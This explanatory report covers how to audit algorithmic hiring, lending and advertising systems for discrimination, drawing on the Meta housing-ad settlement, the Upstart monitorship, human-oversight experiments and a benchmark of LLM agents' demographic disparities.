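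Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction by buying pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one of each pair as housing, which switched the correction on. They bought 36 pairs, 18 to test for race and 18 for sex, using six different advertisements. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 uncorrected cases and below 10% in all 18 corrected ones. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the correction.

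The correction therefore worked by the settlement's own measure, although one step in the analysis makes it look better. As outsiders, the researchers couldn't see the true make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the corrected advertisements, which will tend to be close to their own average. The large change in who saw the advertisements doesn't depend on that estimate.

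Meta had also volunteered to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, where the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested this with an advertisement for a hair product. Without correction, 60% to 65% of its viewers were Black. When they labelled it as a housing advertisement, the share fell to about 43% to 44%, but when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, it was still 55% to 60%. They tested only one product on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a correction audited in one setting may not work as well in another.

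When the two sides agreed on the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reproduces the court's docket as of November 2025, which has no entry ending the agreement early. The Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the latest from October 2024. About five more were due after that under the settlement's timetable, so the page doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting its targets. Unless the two sides agreed on an extension, Meta no longer has any duty under the settlement to report or to keep the system running.

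### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, based on data that includes borrowers' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax test its platform as a neutral monitor. The agreement was to last two years after the monitor's first report.

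The monitor, Relman Colfax, had much better access than Guidehouse, including to the model and the underlying data. It found no sign that individual inputs were acting as close proxies for race or sex, but it found a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. Under US lending law, that finding raises the question of whether a less discriminatory model would serve the business as well, and the monitor identified one that probably would.

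By then Upstart had updated its model. The monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same tests and the same search for alternatives to each new version, whereas a one-off audit would have ended with a recommendation to replace a model that Upstart no longer used. Upstart agreed to most of the monitor's recommendation. It also adopted a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule and would search for a less discriminatory model whenever the impact ratio fell below 0.90. Upstart developed a new search method too, but planned to use it to reduce disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor recommended using it whenever the ratio fell below 0.90, but did not check the method's details before the oversight ended.

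The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how accurate an alternative model has to be. Say the current model's accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error from 79.5% to 80.5%, and a fairer alternative scores 79.7%. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within that margin. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly, which could show that the loss of 0.3 points was real if both had been tested on the same borrowers. Upstart argued that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy.

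Upstart's comparison is better at detecting whether a difference exists, for the same reason that matched pairs are more precise than two separate groups, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The current model was built to maximise the measure in question, so almost any alternative will score slightly lower. The monitor warned that under a rule requiring exactly equal performance, fairer models "may rarely if ever be adopted". Some lenders already let a model's performance drop by up to 5% before they rebuild it, and they would struggle to argue that a smaller loss for the sake of fairness was unacceptable. The two sides could have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing on a tolerable loss before anyone had seen the alternatives.

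The monitorship ended in March 2024 "amid impasse", according to the joint announcement published by Upstart (2024). Nobody had the power to settle the disagreement, whereas the Meta settlement would have let either side go to a judge. But the monitor's public reports describe the disagreement in enough detail for other lenders and regulators to take a position, which a confidential audit would not have allowed.

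### Cost, routine and learning the test

Swap tests are cheap to repeat because a vendor can automate them, but tests that need group labels, later outcomes or expert reviews of files are expensive to repeat. A recurring audit can therefore include a swap test at every update, a check of selection rates every few months, and a check of error rates once enough outcomes have come in. An employer with 30 applicants a month will learn almost nothing from a single monthly test, but it can use the betting method to accumulate evidence over time.

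The worry that audits become routine is harder to answer. An auditor who depends on next year's fee has little reason to look for anything new, and can use an unchanging protocol as an excuse not to. Guidehouse's reviews show how a recurring audit can be reduced to checking the same sums every four months. A contract could reserve part of each audit for something the auditor chooses without telling the firm in advance, such as a different group, a new cue or a purchase of test advertisements.

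Firms also learn what the auditor measures. This is useful when a vendor studies a good test and removes the bias it detects, but a firm can sometimes improve its score without helping anyone. Imana and colleagues point out several ways Meta could have done so under its settlement. The formula counts views, so Meta could balance an advertisement by showing it repeatedly to the same few people. The targets count advertisements, so one with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million, and Meta could meet them by correcting only small campaigns. It could also balance an audience by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group and no more in the other. The researchers don't show that Meta did any of this deliberately.

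Some of the same effects still appeared in the experiments. The corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less with the correction than without it. Running a separate campaign for each group, with equal shares of the budget, reached more people in every group, so fairness did not require the loss in reach.

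New test cases would not have exposed this fault, because it was in the metric. A recurring audit should therefore include at least one measure of what people actually receive, such as how many different people in each group saw the housing advertisement. The auditor should be free to add another measure once the firm has learned to optimize for the first.

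## Auditing how people use the system

An audit of the invented screener's model leaves out the recruiters, who choose which of the recommended applicants to interview. The whole process can fail a test that the model and the recruiters each pass separately.

### How two passes make a fail

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
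|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Recruiters interview | 300 of 500 (60%) | 225 of 450 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Whole process | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) | 0.75 |

Both stages pass the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it. When each stage draws only on people who passed the one before, the ratios multiply, and 0.90 × 0.83 is about 0.75. Three stages with a ratio of 0.90 each would give 0.73. If the vendor audited only the model and the employer audited only its recruiters, both could truthfully publish a pass.

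Recruiters may also interview applicants whom the model rejected. Suppose they interview 50 of the 500 rejected applicants from group A and 22 of the 550 from group B. The totals rise to 350 and 247 interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.71. An auditor who followed only the recommended applicants would miss this.

A gap at the second stage can result from whom the model let through, so it doesn't prove that the recruiters are biased. If the model is stricter with group B, the members of group B who pass will tend to be stronger candidates, and fair recruiters would interview a larger share of them. Equal interview rates could then hide bias against group B. To check, the auditor can have experts rate a sample of the recommended files without seeing the scores or the applicants' groups, and then compare interview rates for applicants with similar ratings.

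### Counting people at each stage

A workflow audit starts with a map of every point where a person or software can advance, delay or end an application. The written procedure may be out of date, so the auditor should also trace a random sample of real applications from arrival to outcome.

At each stage, the auditor records the cut-off and who can change it, the order in which staff see the cases, and what happens if nobody acts. If unopened applications expire after 30 days, a recruiter who reads from the top of the list rejects the people at the bottom without deciding on them. The auditor also counts how many people from each group enter and leave each stage.

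Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, made this kind of count at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by a model, which they can use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. This table shows the women's rate divided by the men's at each step:

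| Step | Recruiter skipped the model's list | Recruiter used the list, then searched |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter sees the CV in a list of results | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Recruiter opens the CV | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Recruiter contacts the candidate | 0.81 | 0.85 |

If Jobindex had contacted the same number of people from the top of the model's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. The model therefore fails the four-fifths rule even though the whole process passes, which is the reverse of the invented example. Women were already at a disadvantage in the results that recruiters saw, and the recruiters' choices then closed part of the gap. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in those results, so the gap probably comes more from what the searches and the model favour than from how recruiters react to a woman's name.

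Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together are fairer than either alone. This conclusion is less certain because recruiters chose when to use the list and may have skipped it for different kinds of job. The jobs do seem to have differed, since the ratio for the model's full list was 0.66 on the vacancies where recruiters used it and 0.64 on all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 where they skipped it. That difference could explain most or all of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

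The ratios also compare all the women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so a vacancy for an electrician lowers the ratio even if the recruiter is fair. Jobindex doesn't learn whom employers hire, so the ratios don't cover hiring decisions.

### Comparing overrides by group

An override is a decision that goes against the model's recommendation. A single override rate for each group can be misleading, as the invented example shows:

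| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, but recruiters said no | 200 | 225 |
| Rejected, but recruiters said yes | 50 | 22 |
| All overrides | 250 of 1,000 | 247 of 1,000 |

Recruiters overrode the model equally often for both groups, but group B had more harmful overrides and fewer than half as many helpful ones. The auditor should therefore count harmful and helpful overrides separately.

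An early experiment found the same pattern. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate the risk that real defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A randomly chosen group of the workers also saw a computer's risk score. This group matched the score 40.8% of the time for both Black and white defendants. But they estimated a higher risk than the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and a lower risk for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

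When Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' criminal records and other details, race was no longer significantly associated with these departures. The workers seem to have raised their estimates because of earlier arrests and convictions, which the score already included. An auditor who adjusted for criminal record could report that race had no effect, while one who compared defendants with equal scores would report a large racial gap. Both results belong in the report, because mistakenly counting a conviction twice hurts Black defendants more, even if nobody is thinking about race.

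The auditor also needs to know whether the overrides were right. In this experiment, the workers who saw the score wrongly predicted trouble for 14.8% of the defendants who caused none, while the score alone did so for 10.1%. Their departures from the score made their predictions worse on average. But a nurse who overrides a hospital model may be acting on information the model doesn't have. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin that studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The auditor should therefore count overrides near the cut-off, and their later outcomes, separately.

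Researchers can also find that staff ignore most of a system's advice, which an audit of its scores alone would miss. Green and Chen give the example of Kentucky, which required courts to use a risk assessment in 2011. The tool recommended releasing 90% of defendants without bail money, but the share released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. The tool had no effect on racial disparities.

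### Isolating the model's influence

Override records can't show what staff would have decided without the model. To find out, the auditor needs an experiment in which different people judge the same cases, with chance deciding who sees what:

- One group judges the cases alone.
- Another sees recommendations from a model that treats the groups equally.
- A third sees recommendations from a biased model.
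- The auditor also records what each model would have decided by itself.

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of having advice at all, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the bias. Comparing the third group's decisions with the biased model's advice shows how much of the bias people correct. Each person should judge a case only once, because they may remember their first answer.

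Green and Chen used a simple measure of how far advice moves people:

influence = (average judgement with advice − average judgement alone) / (model's output − average judgement alone)

If people who don't see the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 40% and people who see it say 37%, the score's influence is 0.7. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they matched it. When the score was higher than the estimates made without it, it influenced the workers more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). When it was lower, its influence was almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60.

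The participants were members of the public who made no real decisions. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) acknowledges this weakness but argues that such studies can still reveal general patterns in how people use advice. Judges may behave differently, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a court.

### Recruiters who see biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a similar experiment on hiring. (This is a different Wilson from the one who audited pymetrics.) They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people they had recruited online in the United States. In each task, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five men for interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and was included to catch participants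 who weren't paying attention. Names and student or community groups on the CVs signalled race.

Since there were four good candidates and three places, participants had to favour one race or the other. They did the first task without advice and the rest with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set these themselves, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs. These are the results for the better-paid jobs, such as construction manager:

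| Recommendations | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and corrected only a little of the severe bias. The severe bias towards White candidates had an influence of about 0.8 by Green and Chen's measure. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs, where severe bias against White candidates cut the share of choices favouring them from 41% to 14%.

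The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a biased model. The candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the advice, and they couldn't choose two from each side. Real candidates differ more, and a recruiter may have to explain a bad hire. But recruiters under time pressure do face many similar CVs, and a recommendation can easily determine which candidates they choose.

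Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13 points in some comparisons, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

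### Professionals in hiring, lending and medicine

Experienced staff follow advice less closely, but it still affects them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), tested 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if that person had done more sums or repaid more money.

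About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third saw grades from what the researchers called a fair model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who saw the fair model's grades had no such preference, and those who saw the biased model's grades favoured men. The biased model also turned choices against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The warning evidently didn't protect applicants, since participants followed the biased model as readily as the fair one.

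Participants didn't follow either model very closely. They chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap was large. Wilson and colleagues found much closer agreement, perhaps because their candidates were nearly interchangeable. In the European study, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had their own views about each. Their stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices just as much with a model as without one.

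EU Policy Lab (2025), a policy unit of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The evidence supports this conclusion for the kind of oversight tested, in which one person sees a grade and clicks a name, but it doesn't show what trained reviewers with more time and regular feedback could do. The "fair" model may not have been entirely fair, because it still used income, which differs between men and women.

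The evidence in medicine is thinner. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. The doctors answered questions about risk and treatment, read advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. With about 25 doctors for each patient, only a very large difference would stand out from chance. Because every doctor received advice, the design also can't separate the effect of the advice from that of reconsidering the case. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that discusses the trial, describes AI's ability to reduce doctors' bias as uncertain.

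A hospital could improve on this design by giving each of its own doctors a dozen invented cases, varying the patient's description from doctor to doctor, and having some doctors reconsider their answers without advice.

### Interviews, observation and appeals

The auditor should interview the people who use the system and watch them work. Interviews can reveal reasons that the logs don't record. The 13 participants whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer could provide both the guidance and the feedback without changing the model.

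Staff are less reliable judges of a model's quality or its effect on them. The workers in Green and Chen's experiment had a fair idea of how much the score influenced them, but couldn't tell how accurate or fair it was. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. In the CV experiment, among participants who said the recommendations hadn't been important, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed choices by only about 4 points on average, but severe bias in the other direction changed them by 49 points. So a recruiter who says "I just use it as a guide" may still be strongly influenced by some kinds of bias.

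The auditor can test such claims by observing whether recruiters open the full application or only read the score, and how long they spend on each one. If a recruiter approves 60 recommendations in ten minutes, the model's recommendations are in practice the final decisions. The auditor can also add invented applications with obviously wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many of these errors the recruiters catch.

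Appeals need the same kind of test. Few appeals could mean that applicants are satisfied, or that they don't know they can appeal. New York's State Comptroller phoned the city's complaints system and learned how badly it worked, and an auditor can likewise submit test appeals to an employer. The auditor should check that the reviewer looks at the original application, not just the same score, and has the power to change the result. The report should give each group's number of appeals and the share that succeed.

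An employer can offer an alternative assessment that is useless in practice. For example, a blind applicant might ask for another way to take a video test and hear back only after the employer has filled the job. The auditor should compare how long these requests take and how often the people who make them reach an interview.

### Agents that act with little review

Some employers let an AI agent carry out several hiring steps. It might read applications, look candidates up online, email them questions and book interviews, while a recruiter sees only the final list. Auditors then have few human overrides to examine, and bias can enter at any step.

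AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, is an attempt to measure whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions. It has three tasks:

- In hiring, the model decides whether to advance a candidate and gives a quality score from 0 to 100.
- In lending, it approves or refuses a loan and picks one of five interest-rate levels.
- In medical triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates the urgency from 1 to 5.

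Each invented profile appears under names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decides under five sets of instructions. One tells it to answer directly, one to reason first, and one to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. A fourth lets it ask for one more piece of information, and the fifth, a control, adds extra text without asking for reasoning.

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. After correction for multiple comparisons, scores differed significantly between groups in four combinations, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The test establishes only that the groups'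 scores differed, so it is less certain that White men's names score lowest.

Only one combination of model and instructions produced a ratio below four-fifths. Anthropic's Sonnet, answering directly, advanced 50% of the applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each group had 48 decisions, from 24 profiles run twice, so the gap was seven decisions. The more elaborate instructions did not consistently increase the gaps.

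These results are limited evidence of how agents behave at work, because each "agent" was a single request to a model. It used no tools, and nothing happened as a result of its decision. Even when a model responded with a request for more information, it received none and decided anyway. The hiring test would nearly always detect a large effect, but would miss a moderate one about a third of the time. A yes-or-no decision also didn't suit the triage task well because, as a clinician who reviewed the cases pointed out, triage sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away.

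Requests for more information are still worth measuring. Anthropic's Haiku responded with one in 16.7% of hiring decisions about Black women and 8.3% of those about White women. That difference could easily be due to chance. In a live system, though, each extra request would delay the application, and the candidate might miss the email.

To audit a working agent, the auditor should run matched pairs through the whole process in a test copy, with invented inboxes, calendars and web pages. The log should record every search, message and decision so the auditor can find the first step where the two versions diverge. The auditor should also rerun each pair unchanged, since a random difference early on can change what the agent does later. Testing the parts separately isn't enough. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation in which several credit-scoring agents together produced a bias that the researchers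 couldn't trace to any one agent.

The auditor should also examine which cases the agent refers to a person. If it refers 10% of group A's borderline applications to a recruiter and 5% of group B's, a mistake in one of group B's is half as likely to be corrected. An outside reviewer should therefore check a random sample of all the agent's decisions, including those it did not refer.

### Small numbers and staff who know they are watched

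Override counts soon become too small to interpret. If a recruiter handles 30 applications from each group, the gap in interview rates has to reach about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Combining recruiters who do the same job gives a larger sample, but opposite biases could cancel out. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the gender ratio. This suggests that combining recruiters did little harm there, although ratios for single vacancies are so noisy that they could hide real differences between recruiters.

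Staff may also take more care while an auditor is present. The best protection is to use logs from the months before the audit was announced, and comparing them with logs from the audit period shows whether behaviour changed. In an experiment, the researchers can hide the exact purpose. Goh's team told the doctors that the trial was about how AI advice affected their decisions, but not that it also examined the patient's race and sex, according to the later report, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. An employer could tell staff that audits happen throughout the year without saying when or what they measure.

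Confidentiality is harder to settle. Decision logs and interview notes contain private details about applicants, and a table of overrides in a small office can reveal a recruiter's identity. If the employer uses the results to punish people, recruiters may stop overriding the model or record only safe reasons for overrides. The auditor can replace names with codes and report results by team. But the employer may have a duty to act if a recruiter is clearly rejecting people because of their race, so everyone should agree beforehand when the auditor will reveal a name.

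### Divided responsibility

The vendor usually designs the score, the display and the default settings. The employer chooses the cut-off, trains the recruiters and decides how much time they have. Either can blame the other for a poor result, and courts have not yet settled how far a vendor such as Workday is liable for its customers' decisions.

Neither can treat 0.80 as its own target, because the two ratios multiply. In the invented example, the model's 0.90 and the recruiters' 0.83 give about 0.75 for the whole process. To reach 0.80, the recruiters' ratio would have to rise to 0.89, or the model's to 0.96, if the other stayed the same. The contract should therefore set a target for the whole process and state who keeps the logs for each stage, who investigates a gap and who pays for the repair.

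The auditor can help assign responsibility by running the same applications with the vendor's default settings and then with the employer's. If the gap appears only at the employer's higher cut-off, the employer can lower the cut-off at once. If a gap appears when recruiters see a red warning beside low scores but not when they see the score alone, the vendor should redesign the screen, even though the recruiters make the biased choices.

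### Comparing with decisions made without the tool

Whether the tool did harm at a ratio of 0.75 depends on what recruiters would have done without it. If they would have interviewed 30% of group A and 18% of group B, a ratio of 0.60, removing the tool would widen the gap. If their ratio would have been 0.95, the tool is the likely cause of the gap.

Studies have found AI systems both less and more biased than people working without them. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which automated CV screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. At Jobindex, by contrast, the model's list alone would have been less balanced than the recruiters' own searches. In the CV experiment, people showed no significant preference for either race until they saw biased advice.

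A tool can also improve decisions for everyone even when people use it unevenly. In Green and Chen's experiment, workers who saw the risk score wrongly predicted trouble less often than those who didn't (14.8% against 17.7%), and their accuracy improved by a similar proportion for both races. Their false positive rate was still twice as high for Black defendants (18.3%) as for white defendants (9.0%). An auditor would miss this disparity by comparing only the averages, but would recommend dropping the score after comparing only the races.

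The best comparison is between recruiters randomly assigned to use the tool and recruiters randomly assigned to work without it. Assigning recruiters is safer than assigning individual applications, because the tool's scores may influence a recruiter's later unaided decisions. An employer with few recruiters could introduce the tool in one office at a time, in random order. If the tool is already in use everywhere, recruiters can judge a sample of past applications again without the scores, provided they haven't seen those applications before.

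Records from before the employer bought the tool are cheaper to use but less reliable, since the applicants, the jobs and the number of vacancies may have changed. The audit must also test recruiters under realistic conditions, because a recruiter who has an hour to read ten CVs may be very fair but might read only the first 200 when faced with 2,000 applications.

A process that improves on the old one may still be unacceptable. An employer whose ratio has risen from 0.60 to 0.75 may be able to raise it further by lowering the cut-off or hiding the score until the recruiter has read the application. The auditor can add those versions to the same experiment, so that the employer can compare them with the current tool and with no tool.
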